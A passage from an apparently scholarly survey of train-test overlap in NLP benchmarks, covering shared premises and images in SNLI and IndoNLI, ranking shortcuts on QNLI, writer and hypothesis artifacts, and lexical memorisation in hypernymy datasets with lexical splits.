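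Shared photographs may also hurt performance on some items, because SNLI's labels depend on what the caption says and a photograph usually shows more. Vu and colleagues had annotators check 527 SNLI test items with and without the picture. For 31 percent of the neutral items, the label was right for the text but wrong once the annotators saw the photograph. This happened with only 1 percent each of the entailments and contradictions.

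In one example, the premise is "People trying to get warm" and the hypothesis is "People are outside on a chilly day". The two seem unrelated without the picture. If a text-only model had learned from another caption of the same photograph that these people were outdoors, it would lean towards entailment, but the official label is neutral. For pairs labelled entailment or contradiction, what the model remembered about the photograph would nearly always agree with the label.

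To benefit from a shared image, a text-only model would also have to work out that two differently worded captions describe the same scene, which is much harder than recognising a repeated sentence. Shared images therefore probably have little effect on text-only SNLI scores, but no result discussed here measures that effect.

The same 31 percent is a more direct problem for SNLI-VE, which keeps SNLI's labels but replaces the captions with photographs. If the sample is representative, nearly a third of its neutral labels are wrong for the picture. Xie and colleagues, citing Vu and colleagues, considered such changes tolerable. That seems too lenient, because the best model on the benchmark beat the hypothesis-only model by about four points.

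### Passages and articles

A reading benchmark can likewise be split by paragraph or by article. SQuAD holds out whole articles, so no article contributes paragraphs to both training and test. Splitting it by paragraph would have been equivalent to splitting SNLI by caption. SQuAD has about 200 questions per article and at most five per paragraph, so each article supplies at least 40 paragraphs. If a random tenth of the paragraphs had been held out, each test paragraph would have had about 35 other paragraphs from its article in the training set. An article about a war names the same generals and battles throughout, so a model could have learned many of the answers from those paragraphs.

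A dataset can keep premises separate between its development and test sets without separating either from the training data. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) describes an Indonesian inference dataset for which 27 computer science students wrote six hypotheses per premise, two for each label. Other annotators checked 4,489 of the students' 14,728 items. The researchers divided the 4,398 items with an agreed label into a development set and a test set that have no premises in common. All the other items became training data, including the 91 on which the annotators could not agree.

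The rule against shared premises applies to the development and test sets. It does not mention the training set, where sharing would matter most because that is what the model learns from. How much sharing there is depends on how the researchers chose the items to check:

- If they chose items one by one, a test item's five siblings would each have a 70 percent chance of being in training. Only about 0.2 percent of test items would have a premise that is new to the model.
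- If they checked all six hypotheses for each chosen premise, only the 91 disputed items could bring a development or test premise into training. At most 455 of the 4,398 items, or about 10 percent, would then share a premise with a training item.

The scores do show that something carries over from the students' training items to the students' test items. Mahendra and colleagues also had five experts write a separate test set, and they trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, on different data. These are its accuracies in percent:

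| Training data | Students' test set | Experts' test set |
|---|---|---|
| IndoNLI | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| An equal amount of MultiNLI, translated into Indonesian | 76.7 | 71.1 |

Training on IndoNLI instead of translated text raised the score on the student-written test set by 5.6 points and lowered it on the expert-written set by 0.8. If the advantage came only from better Indonesian, it should have appeared on both. Shared premises could explain part of the gain, but so could the students' writing habits, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

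Some datasets should be split by question rather than by premise. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes SciTail, whose hypotheses come from science exam questions and whose premises are sentences retrieved from the web. If a search returns several sentences for one question, the resulting items have the same hypothesis but different premises, so a split by premise could put some of them in training and others in test.

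### Test items that help answer each other

Items within a test set can also share material. A system can then use one test item to answer another, which can inflate its score much as train-test overlap can.

The best-documented case is QNLI, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks widely used from 2018. Wang and colleagues made QNLI from SQuAD by pairing each question with each sentence of its paragraph and dropping pairs with few words in common. The system has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. Wang and colleagues chose this format partly to remove the assumption, made in SQuAD, that the answer is always present.

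In the first release, a system could gather the candidate sentences for a question and pick the best one. This is easier than judging each sentence alone, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Sentence with the answer | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Question 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Judging the sentences one at a time requires a single cut-off score for all questions. No cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the wrong sentence for question 2 scores higher than the right sentence for question 1. The model makes no mistakes if it only has to choose the higher-scoring sentence for each question.

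Liu and colleagues used this approach in their system, MT-DNN, which builds on BERT. It computes a relevance score, Rel, for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 for each question:

P(A | Q) = exp(Rel(Q, A)) / Σ exp(Rel(Q, A′))

The sum runs over all candidates A′ for question Q, and training raises the probability of the right one. On the development set of the first release, BERT scored 90.5 percent when it judged each pair alone. The same pretrained model scored 96.1 percent with ranking, and 97.4 percent after also training on the other GLUE tasks. Liu and colleagues took the 5.6-point gain from ranking as evidence of how much the formulation of a problem matters.

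Signal detection theory suggests that the gain did not require better reading. If the scores of right and wrong sentences follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, a model that judges sentences singly with the best cut-off is right with probability Φ(d/2). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The same model is right with probability Φ(d/√2) when it compares one right and one wrong sentence whose scores are independent. An accuracy of 90.5 percent on single sentences implies that d is about 2.62, which gives Φ(1.85), or 96.8 percent, for pairs. MT-DNN's single-task version scored slightly less than that.

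The first release expired on 30 January 2019. Wang and colleagues state that the updated version removes the possibility of solving the easier task. On that version, Liu and colleagues report 92.4 percent for BERT and 92.9 percent for MT-DNN. MT-DNN's lead was therefore half a point, down from almost seven points on the first release.

The update does not seem to have fully solved the problem. Six months later, the paper that introduced *RoBERTa* (2019), a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, reported that recent entries on the GLUE leaderboard still used ranking, which meant finding candidate answers in the training set, comparing them and marking one as correct. The researchers wrote that this "significantly simplifies the task", but they did the same for their own test entry so that it could compete. RoBERTa scored 98.9 percent on the test set with ranking and 94.7 percent on the development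 set without it.

The bell-curve formula predicts 98.9 percent from 94.7. The exact match is partly luck, since the test entry combined several models and the development score came from single models, but ranking can account for a difference of this size. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also describes matching identical questions to recover the pairs, and its entry scored 98.8 percent.

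Train-test overlap also occurs when a question's candidates are split between the training and test sets. If a question has one right and one wrong candidate, the training label of one reveals the test label of the other, as in the groups of three hypotheses above.

The effect on GLUE's overall ranking was small but not negligible. A gain of 4.2 points on one of the nine tasks adds almost half a point to the average, and in July 2019 the two leading systems were only 0.1 points apart. Both systems ranked pairs against each other, so comparing them was fair in this respect, but comparing either with BERT was unfair because BERT judged each pair on its own.

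RoBERTa's 94.7 percent on QNLI is a better guide than a ranking score to whether it can tell if a particular sentence answers a question. A system that ranks candidate sentences can assume that one of them is right, and QNLI was designed to remove that assumption. Ranking is arguably the more realistic task, since a search engine normally has many candidate sentences to choose from, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) describes several datasets built for ranking sentences that answer a question above those that do not.

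More recent datasets still contain groups of examples that share a text. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) uses repeated texts in Vietnamese versions of QNLI and MultiNLI to build openly labelled ranking tasks, with more than 1,000 samples from QNLI and more than 3,000 from MultiNLI. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish QNLI that matches every correct sentence with one wrong sentence from the same paragraph, so that a system cannot succeed by recognising the topic. If both members of such a pair are in the test set, however, a system can rank them against each other, and if one is in the training data, its label may give away the other's. Preventing both problems would require including only one candidate per question in the test set and leaving the other out of the training data.

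## Hypotheses and writers shared between training and test

A hypothesis from the training set can recur in the test set with a new premise. If a model was trained on "The shop is open" with the label contradiction, it can repeat that label without using the new premise. The repeated label may or may not be right for the new pair.

### When a stored label helps and when it hurts

Suppose that a share s of the test items have a hypothesis from training, and that the stored label is right for a share m of those. A model uses the stored label wherever it has one, and would otherwise be right with probability c. Its accuracy is

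s × m + (1 − s) × c

Repeated hypotheses therefore raise the score if m is above c and lower it if m is below c. "Nobody is outside" contradicts most captions of outdoor scenes, so its stored label will usually be right. But a stored label that is right 80 percent of the time still lowers the score of a model that would get 90 percent right by reading.

WNLI is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues made it from sentences with an ambiguous pronoun by replacing the pronoun with each person or thing it might refer to. The system has to decide whether the original sentence entails the new one. Many such sentences come in pairs, in which a small change switches what the pronoun refers to. Here is an invented example with four items:

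| Part | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nora lent Ruth an umbrella because she had two. | Nora had two. | Entailment |
| Training | Nora lent Ruth an umbrella because she had two. | Ruth had two. | Not entailment |
| Development | Nora borrowed Ruth's umbrella because she had two. | Nora had two. | Not entailment |
| Development | Nora borrowed Ruth's umbrella because she had two. | Ruth had two. | Entailment |

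A model that has memorised the two training labels gets both development items wrong, while random guessing would get one right on average. If half of a development set were such items and the model guessed on the rest, it would score 25 percent. Wang and colleagues say only that WNLI's training and development sets "sometimes" share hypotheses, which is not enough to calculate how far below chance a memorising model would score.

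WNLI's test set, by contrast, has 146 items from new sentences based on fiction books, and Wang and colleagues do not report any shared hypotheses there. Always answering "not entailment" scores 65.1 percent on this set. None of their systems did better, and they entered that score for all of them. Nangia and Bowman reported in *Human vs. Muppet* (May 2019) that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had yet beaten this baseline, although crowdworkers scored 95.9 percent.

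Nangia and Bowman attribute low scores on the task to the small training set (634 items) and the lack of simple cues, whereas some researchers had excused their own low scores by suggesting that the task was broken. The shared hypotheses may have added to the difficulty, because a team that chooses between training runs by development score would tend to reject the runs that had learned the training items best. Later systems still solved the task. HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Wnli* lists 92.5 percent for XLNet, 94.5 for DeBERTa and 95.9, equal to the human score, for a Turing NLR model.

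### Hypotheses that recur by design

Lawyers look for the same information in every contract of a given type. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) therefore pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." The training set has 423 contracts, the development set 61 and the test set 123. No contract appears in more than one set, but every test hypothesis also appears in training, paired with each of the 423 contracts there.

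A baseline that gives each hypothesis its most common label, without using the contract, scores 67.4 percent. Koreeda and Manning's system, based on the larger version of BERT, scored 87.5 percent. When they replaced each of the 17 hypotheses with its own arbitrary symbol, removing the text but keeping the hypotheses distinct, the system still scored 84.9 percent. The text of the hypotheses accounted for only 2.6 points of the system's 20.1-point gain over the baseline.

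A ContractNLI score measures how well a system answers 17 known questions about new agreements. A firm with those 17 questions needs to know this, and for its purpose the repetition does not inflate the score. But the score is poor evidence that the system could judge a new hypothesis, a problem Koreeda and Manning leave to future work. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, makes the narrower meaning explicit by treating each hypothesis as a separate task.

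### Repeats that a duplicate check misses

In C-STS, a benchmark for rating the similarity of two sentences under a given condition, only two of the 4,732 test items appear in full in the training set, but 41 percent of the test conditions do. A search for duplicate items would miss this overlap in conditions.

The 41 percent figure probably understates how many test items have a condition that also appears in the training data, because it seems to count each distinct condition once. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* reports 804 recurring conditions, which implies about 1,973 distinct test conditions, of which 1,169 are new. If each new condition occurs in only one test item, the other 3,563 items, or 75 percent, have a condition from the training data. That is the upper limit, but the true share may be close to it because common conditions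 are the most likely to recur. "The number of people" alone accounts for 520 of the 11,342 training items.

The researchers warn that the overlap may lead to overestimates, but they do not compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the effect on scores is unknown. A familiar condition also helps less in predicting the answer if its ratings vary. In their examples, some sentence pairs compared on the number of people are rated 1 and others 4. Learning how people usually rate such comparisons may be a legitimate part of the task.

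### New hypotheses with familiar wording

Annotation artifacts often let a model guess the label of a hypothesis it has never seen. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, which considers only single words and pairs of adjacent words, scored 67.0 percent on SNLI and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label scores 34 to 35 percent on these test sets.

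No single word explains these results, because each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2 percent of the contradictions. Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. Some of the writers' habits may come from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment by turning "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

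Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets and beat the majority-class baseline on six. It did not beat the baseline on DPR, a pronoun dataset built much like WNLI. Each premise in DPR has one correct and one incorrect hypothesis, and the classifier scored 49.95 percent, exactly the baseline. On SciTail it scored 66.6 percent, against a baseline of 60.0. If SciTail's training and test sets share any hypotheses, that might explain part of this gain.

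Saxon and colleagues later studied ten datasets, including several whose makers had tried to remove such cues. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on one sentence of each pair and compared them with models that saw both. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Sentence shown | One sentence | Both sentences | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 71.6 | 90.6 | 33.8 |
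| FEVER | Premise | 63.5 | 74.7 | 33.3 |
| OCNLI (Chinese) | Hypothesis | 61.5 | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| SICK | Hypothesis | 60.0 | 87.8 | 56.0 |
| XNLI | Hypothesis | 55.0 | 73.7 | 33.3 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis | 48.2 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| CAugNLI | Premise | 41.9 | 84.7 | 33.9 |

CAugNLI did well because people revised existing sentences so that the label changed, which gives similar sentences different labels. Automatic cleaning worked less well. On a "debiased" version of SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis could still reach 65.3 percent accuracy.

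For the XNLI result, Saxon and colleagues trained the model on MultiNLI in English and tested it on translations into 14 other languages. It scored only about five points lower than on MultiNLI itself, so the cues are not tied to particular English words. The model must have learned something about what writers choose to say, such as denying something, as well as how they say it.

This regularity of wording and content persists when training and test sentences are kept separate, but it can weaken when people produce the hypotheses in a different way. Wang and colleagues took hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on sentence pairs that experts had constructed by hand. The classifiers scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent, which is close to chance.

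However, a new procedure can introduce new cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the source of the ANLI dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues paid people to write hypotheses that fooled a current model. They did this in three rounds, using stronger models each time. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypotheses and trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29 and 33 percent on the three test sets. Adding ANLI to its training data raised the scores to between 43 and 50 percent. In the last two rounds, giving it the premises too added less than three points.

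The full model may still have used the premise. In the third round, Saxon and colleagues found that only about 27 percent of test items were answered correctly by both of their models, and another 21 percent by the hypothesis-only model alone. The two models had similar scores but often succeeded on different items. A hypothesis-only score therefore shows how well a model can do from the hypothesis alone, but subtracting it from the full model's score doesn't show how much that model relied on the premise.

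For a more direct comparison, Gururangan and colleagues labelled the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong "hard". DIIN, the strongest of the three full models they tested, scored 72.7 percent on SNLI's hard items and 86.5 on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 84.7 on the hard items and 92.6 on the whole set, so the gap had narrowed from about 14 points to 8. Some of the remaining gap may have causes other than cues, since the items the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong may also be difficult or wrongly labelled.

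### Writers who appear in both parts

A few people often write most of a dataset, and a random split puts their work in both training and test. If one writer tends to make wrong answers longer than right ones, a model can learn this in training and use it on that writer's test items. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in MultiNLI and the multiple-choice datasets OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

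"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" reports that adding the writer's identity to each item raised BERT's accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA, 1.7 on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on MultiNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. The paper also tests whether BERT can identify the writers from the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the most productive MultiNLI writers.

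The main experiment held writers out. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues chose five groups of five people who had written few items, trained BERT on everyone else's work and tested it on the group's. They compared each result with a random split of the same size. The last column gives the average change in accuracy over the five groups, with the range in brackets:

| Dataset | Items | Writers | Change with unseen writers, in points |
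|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −16.7 (−23.3 to −12.4) |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −1.1 (−9.5 to +6.5) |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −0.8 (−4.6 to +2.5) |

Accuracy fell in all five OpenBookQA groups, although the individual figures are imprecise because each group had only about 44 to 131 questions. There was no consistent drop in the other two datasets.

A model could score lower on a new writer's questions because it has not learned that writer's habits, or because that writer's questions are harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of that person's items into training, removing other items to keep the training set the same size. If the items were only harder, a few examples should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and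 CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MultiNLI.

The experiment is good evidence that a random split inflates scores on the two question sets, though writing style may not be the only reason. OpenBookQA's writers based each question on a given scientific fact. If one person wrote several questions about the same fact, moving some of them into training would also have given the model information about the subject. For MultiNLI, differences in difficulty seem to explain most of the variation between writers.

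Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test. Nie and colleagues did this for part of ANLI, by reserving some writers' items for the test set. Their results, in percent, include models trained with and without ANLI's own training data:

| Model | Trained on ANLI | All test items | Items by reserved writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT | Yes | 50.5 | 46.3 |
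| RoBERTa | No | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| XLNet | Yes | 55.1 | 52.0 |

Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too much on writers' styles, which seems too generous. The reserved writers' items were no harder for models that had not trained on ANLI, yet models that had trained on it scored 3 to 4 points lower on them than on all test items. The gap between reserved and familiar writers must be larger still, because all test items include those by the reserved writers.

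Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's score by 20 to 25 points in each round but by only 16 points on the reserved writers' items, so a different mix of rounds cannot explain the smaller gain either. Something RoBERTa learned from ANLI helped more with familiar writers than with new ones. Writers who had to fool a model may have reused the tricks that worked, and RoBERTa may have learned some of each writer's tricks along with the task.

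## Memorised words in datasets of word pairs

A test item can overlap with the training data in a single word. The effect of this overlap is easiest to isolate in datasets of word pairs, because the pairs have no surrounding sentences.

These datasets test lexical entailment, the relation in which one word entails another. "Cat" entails "animal" because every cat is an animal, but "animal" does not entail "cat". The broader word in such a pair is called a hypernym. Some datasets use a looser definition that also accepts causes and effects, like "flu" and "fever". Inference between sentences often depends on these relations between words. For example, "A cat is on the roof" entails "An animal is on the roof" because "cat" entails "animal".

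Suppose the training data contains the pairs "dog, animal", "cow, animal" and "horse, animal", all labelled as entailment. A classifier may learn to label any pair ending in "animal" as entailment, which is correct for "cat, animal" but wrong for "sofa, animal". Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, call this lexical memorisation. The classifier learns that a particular word in a particular position predicts the label, whatever the other word is.

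### Classifiers that know only the second word

Levy and colleagues used five datasets. The Kotlerman dataset contains hand-labelled pairs of nouns that occur in similar contexts. BLESS and the Baroni dataset take their true pairs from WordNet, a database of word relations. The Turney dataset covers 79 kinds of relation, and the Levy dataset contains nouns from medical statements.

The researchers split each dataset at random, with 70 percent of the pairs for training, 5 percent for validation and 25 percent for testing. They first trained classifiers whose only input was the identity of the second word in each pair. These classifiers treated "animal" and "creature" as unrelated symbols. The researchers then added word vectors, which describe each word by the contexts where it occurs in Wikipedia.

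The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) and recall (the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts). The last column gives the calculated score for a program that accepts every pair. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of true pairs in the dataset, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Dataset | Pairs | True pairs | Second word's identity | With word vectors added | Accepting every pair |
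|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 2,940 | 880 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 14,547 | 1,337 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.168 |
| Baroni | 2,770 | 1,385 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 1,692 | 920 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.704 |
| Levy | 12,602 | 945 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.140 |

The vectors add less than 10 points on the three largest datasets. Levy and colleagues conclude that much of the classifiers' success comes from memorising words.

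The last column makes the evidence look less uniform, because knowing the second word gives a better score than accepting every pair only on BLESS and the Levy dataset. On the Kotlerman dataset, the two classifiers have similar scores because neither does well.

BLESS is the clearest case of memorisation because its hypernym pairs reuse a small set of second words. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) counted only 129 different second words in 1,185 of the dataset's hypernym pairs, or about nine pairs per word. Many are general words like "animal" and "object". With a random split, nearly all of these second words will appear in the training set.

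In the Baroni dataset, by contrast, the false pairs were made by shuffling the words of the true ones, as Roller and Erk (2016) point out in *Relations such as Hypernymy*. A category word therefore appears in false pairs about as often as in true ones. Test words still overlap with training words, but remembering a shared word gives a model almost no information about the label.

### Keeping the words apart

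To rule out memorisation, Levy and colleagues used a lexical split, in which no word of a test pair occurs in any training pair. They randomly divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, then discarded every pair that had one of each. This removed about half of each dataset.

They compared the best classifier for each dataset with the best one that used only the second word's vector. They also tried plain cosine similarity between the two words, with a cut-off chosen on the validation set. Cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot tell "cat, animal" from "animal, cat". These are the F1 scores:

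| Dataset | Best classifier | Second word only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

Ignoring the first word lowers the score by less than five points on four of the five datasets. Cosine similarity beats every trained classifier on Kotlerman and Baroni, but its score of 0.461 on Kotlerman is exactly what accepting every pair would score if the test set has the same share of true pairs as the whole dataset.

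Compared with the random split, the best score falls by 30 points on BLESS, which has very few category words, but by only 3 to 5 points on the other datasets. The comparison is rough, because the test pairs differ and the classifiers on the random split could also use the words' identities.

The second word still predicts the label when it was not in the training data, because a word's vector indicates what kind of word it is. Category words often follow "other" or "any" and come before "such as", and a classifier can learn to recognise these contexts. Levy and colleagues call the words it picks out prototypical hypernyms.

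Roller and Erk confirmed this by inspecting a trained classifier. Few of the words that best matched its learned pattern were in the training data, but the contexts that best matched it were mostly phrases like "animals such as" and "animals including". The classifier had therefore learned something general about category words, so it can still accept any pair that ends in one, even when a lexical split prevents it from memorising "animal".

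### The mismatched-pair test

Levy and colleagues tested for this shortcut by recombining the words of the true pairs in each test set, so that "banana, fruit" and "cat, animal" would give "banana, animal" and "cat, fruit". They removed any combination that was already a true pair in the test set and treated the rest as false. A few of these could be true by accident, since very general words like "object" fit many things.

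They then compared two rates. Recall is the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts, and match error is the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. A classifier that understood the relation would have high recall and low match error. Across all datasets and classifiers, the fitted line was

match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepts 80 percent of the true pairs, such as "banana, fruit", would thus accept about 75 percent of the mismatched ones, such as "banana, animal".

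### Why a linear classifier cannot relate the two words

This failure follows from how the classifiers combine the words. Let x and y be the vectors of the first and second words. A common method joins them end to end and gives the result to a linear support vector machine, which compares each new pair with stored training pairs. Its measure of similarity to a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), called the kernel, is

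K = x · xₛ + y · yₛ

The dot products measure how similar the pairs' first words are and how similar their second words are. The product x · y, which would measure how the new pair's own words relate, does not appear.

The classifier's score is a weighted sum of these similarities plus a constant b. The weights wₛ are positive for true training pairs and negative for false ones. Collecting the terms gives

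score(x, y) = x · (Σ wₛxₛ) + y · (Σ wₛyₛ) + b = f(x) + g(y) + b

Here f depends only on the first word and g only on the second. The classifier accepts a pair if its score is above zero. Suppose it correctly accepts both "cat, animal" and "hammer, tool". Then

f(cat) + g(animal) + b > 0
f(hammer) + g(tool) + b > 0

Adding the two lines and exchanging the second words gives

[f(cat) + g(tool) + b] + [f(hammer) + g(animal) + b] > 0

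At least one bracket must be positive, so the classifier must also accept "cat, tool" or "hammer, animal". More training data cannot change this. Subtracting one vector from the other instead of joining them does not help, because the score is still a sum of one part for each word.

Levy and colleagues overstate the case when they say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw. Squaring the kernel creates products of the first word's features with the second word's, and a classifier could in principle compute x · y from these. But 500-dimensional vectors give 250,000 such products, and these datasets have at most about 15,000 pairs from which to learn their weights.

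Levy and colleagues tried to fix the problem with kernels that include x · y. The slope of the line fell from 0.935 to 0.618, which means the classifiers rejected more mismatched pairs. The new kernel also raised F1 on the Baroni dataset from 0.769 to 0.859, but it gained only two points on BLESS and lost more than five on the Turney dataset. They suspect that separate vectors for two words may not contain enough information about how the words relate.

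### What a lexical split costs

The number of pairs a lexical split discards is easy to estimate. Suppose each word goes to the test vocabulary with probability t and to the training vocabulary otherwise. A pair survives only if both of its words go the same way:

- Both words are training words with probability (1 − t)².
- Both are test words with probability t².
- The words are separated, and the pair is lost, with probability 2t(1 − t).

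At t = 0.5, a quarter of the pairs go to training, a quarter go to test and half are lost, which matches what Levy and colleagues report. With a smaller test vocabulary, fewer pairs are lost, but the test set shrinks quickly. At t = 0.1, only 18 percent of the pairs are lost, but 1 percent go to test.

With three parts, the surviving share is the sum of the squares of the vocabulary shares. To make the surviving pairs divide in given proportions, the vocabulary shares must therefore follow the square roots of those proportions. For 70 percent training, 25 percent test and 5 percent validation, the share of pairs kept is

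1 / (√0.70 + √0.25 + √0.05)² = 1 / 1.560² = 0.41

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, aimed for roughly these proportions with a dataset of 70,679 pairs and kept 28,295 of them, or 40 percent. The formula predicts 20,323 training pairs, and their training set had 20,335.

They gave the validation set its own vocabulary to address a weakness in Levy and colleagues' method. If validation pairs share words with training pairs, choosing settings by validation score will favour those that best help the classifier memorise words, and it will then do worse on the test set.

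The formula gives only an average. Assigning a word like "animal" to one part of the split also assigns all its pairs, so a single assignment can change the size and difficulty of both parts. Roller and Erk found that scores could vary considerably with the random seed used to draw the split, so the result from any single lexical split is less reliable.

As a remedy, they divided the first words into 20 groups and tested on one group at a time. For each test group, they removed every training pair that contained any of its first or second words. This tests each pair exactly once, but the size of the training set varies greatly between groups. With smaller test groups, fewer training pairs have to be removed. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, used 83 groups for pairs like "Marie Curie, scientist" and kept 90 percent of the training data on average.

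### Scores under both splits

Shwartz and colleagues compared several systems on their dataset. Path-based systems use sentences that contain both words, such as "a parrot is a bird", while vector-based systems represent each word separately. HypeNET, the researchers' own system, can use paths alone or combine them with vectors. SLQS, an older measure, compares how general the two words' contexts are and does not learn from training pairs.

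Rei, Gerz and Vulić (2018), in *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network*, later tested newer systems on the same splits. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| System | Random split | Lexical split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLQS | 58.9 | 46.4 | −12.5 |
| Joined word vectors | 74.6 | 63.7 | −10.9 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 76.1 | 66.0 | −10.1 |
| HypeNET, paths and vectors | 90.1 | 70.0 | −20.1 |
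| Roller and Erk's system | 88.6 | 81.1 | −7.5 |
| Rei and colleagues' system | 90.7 | 84.2 | −6.5 |

Adding word vectors to HypeNET raised its score by 14 points on the random split, where test words can also appear in training, but by only 4 on the lexical split. Most of the benefit thus depended on the conditions of the random split.

However, the score of SLQS, which cannot have memorised any training pairs, fell by more than that of the joined vectors. Either the lexical test set is harder, or the smaller validation set led to a worse cut-off for SLQS. So a drop in score between the two splits does not by itself measure memorisation.

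Shwartz and colleagues also argue that HypeNET's drop comes from the patterns it learned, not from memorised words. On the random split, it learned specific patterns, such as "X is a Y published" for magazines. On the lexical split, it learned only the general pattern "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". But the system learns a pattern that works for one category word from that word's training pairs, so this explanation is not entirely separate from overlap.

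The last three systems score nearly the same on the random split, between 88.6 and 90.7, but differ by up to 14 points on the lexical split. The two that do well on the lexical split both compare the two words directly, which the linear classifier does not. Roller and Erk's system uses the similarity of the words as a feature, and Rei and colleagues' system multiplies the two words' transformed vectors element by element.

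HyperLex provides another comparison. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016), in *HyperLex*, asked people to what degree one thing is a type of another and collected at least ten ratings for each of 2,616 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, "girl, person" scored 9.85, while "person, guest" scored 2.88. The dataset comes with two standard splits:

| Split | Training | Validation | Test | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
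| Random | 1,831 | 130 | 655 | 100% |
| Lexical | 1,133 | 85 | 269 | 57% |

Researchers score a system by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if it ranks the pairs exactly as people do. Individual raters agree with each other at about 0.85. Here are some of the results that Rei and colleagues report, including the best ones from the original paper:

| Method | Learns from HyperLex pairs | Random split | Lexical split |
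|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | No | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| Standard vectors, cosine | No | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Vectors adjusted with dictionaries, cosine | No | 0.346 | 0.453 |
| Standard vectors, joined, with regression | Yes | 0.539 | 0.399 |
| Rei and colleagues' system | Yes | 0.658 | 0.475 |
| The same system with extra features and word pairs | Yes | 0.692 | 0.544 |

The two test sets again differ in more than their overlap with training. Methods that learn nothing from HyperLex score from 10 points lower to 11 points higher on the lexical test set than on the random one. Vulić and colleagues attribute the increases partly to verbs, which make up 26 percent of the lexical set and 17 percent of the random set. The adjusted vectors do much better on verbs than on nouns.

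The standard vectors allow a fairer comparison because their cosine scores are almost the same on both test sets. Training raised their correlation by 0.289 on the random split and by 0.146 on the lexical split. The gain was therefore about half as large when the test words were new and the training set was smaller.

People gave "plant, animal" a score of 0.13 and "mammal, animal" a score of 10, but the regression predicted 7.39 and 7.43, apparently because "animal" came second in both pairs.

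The 0.544 in the last row may be inflated by test words seen in training. Rei and colleagues trained that version on about 145,000 extra word pairs from WordNet and a paraphrase database, and they do not mention removing HyperLex's test words from them. Without any extra pairs, their best score on the lexical split was 0.495. This is still well above the scores in *Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019), where eight combinations of vectors and methods scored between 0.265 and 0.384 on part of the same split.

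### Memorisation or too little training data?

A lexical split removes the words shared between the training and test sets, but it also leaves fewer pairs to learn from. *Hypernyms under Siege* disputes the size of the effect that Levy and colleagues found on the grounds that the split also shrinks the training data.

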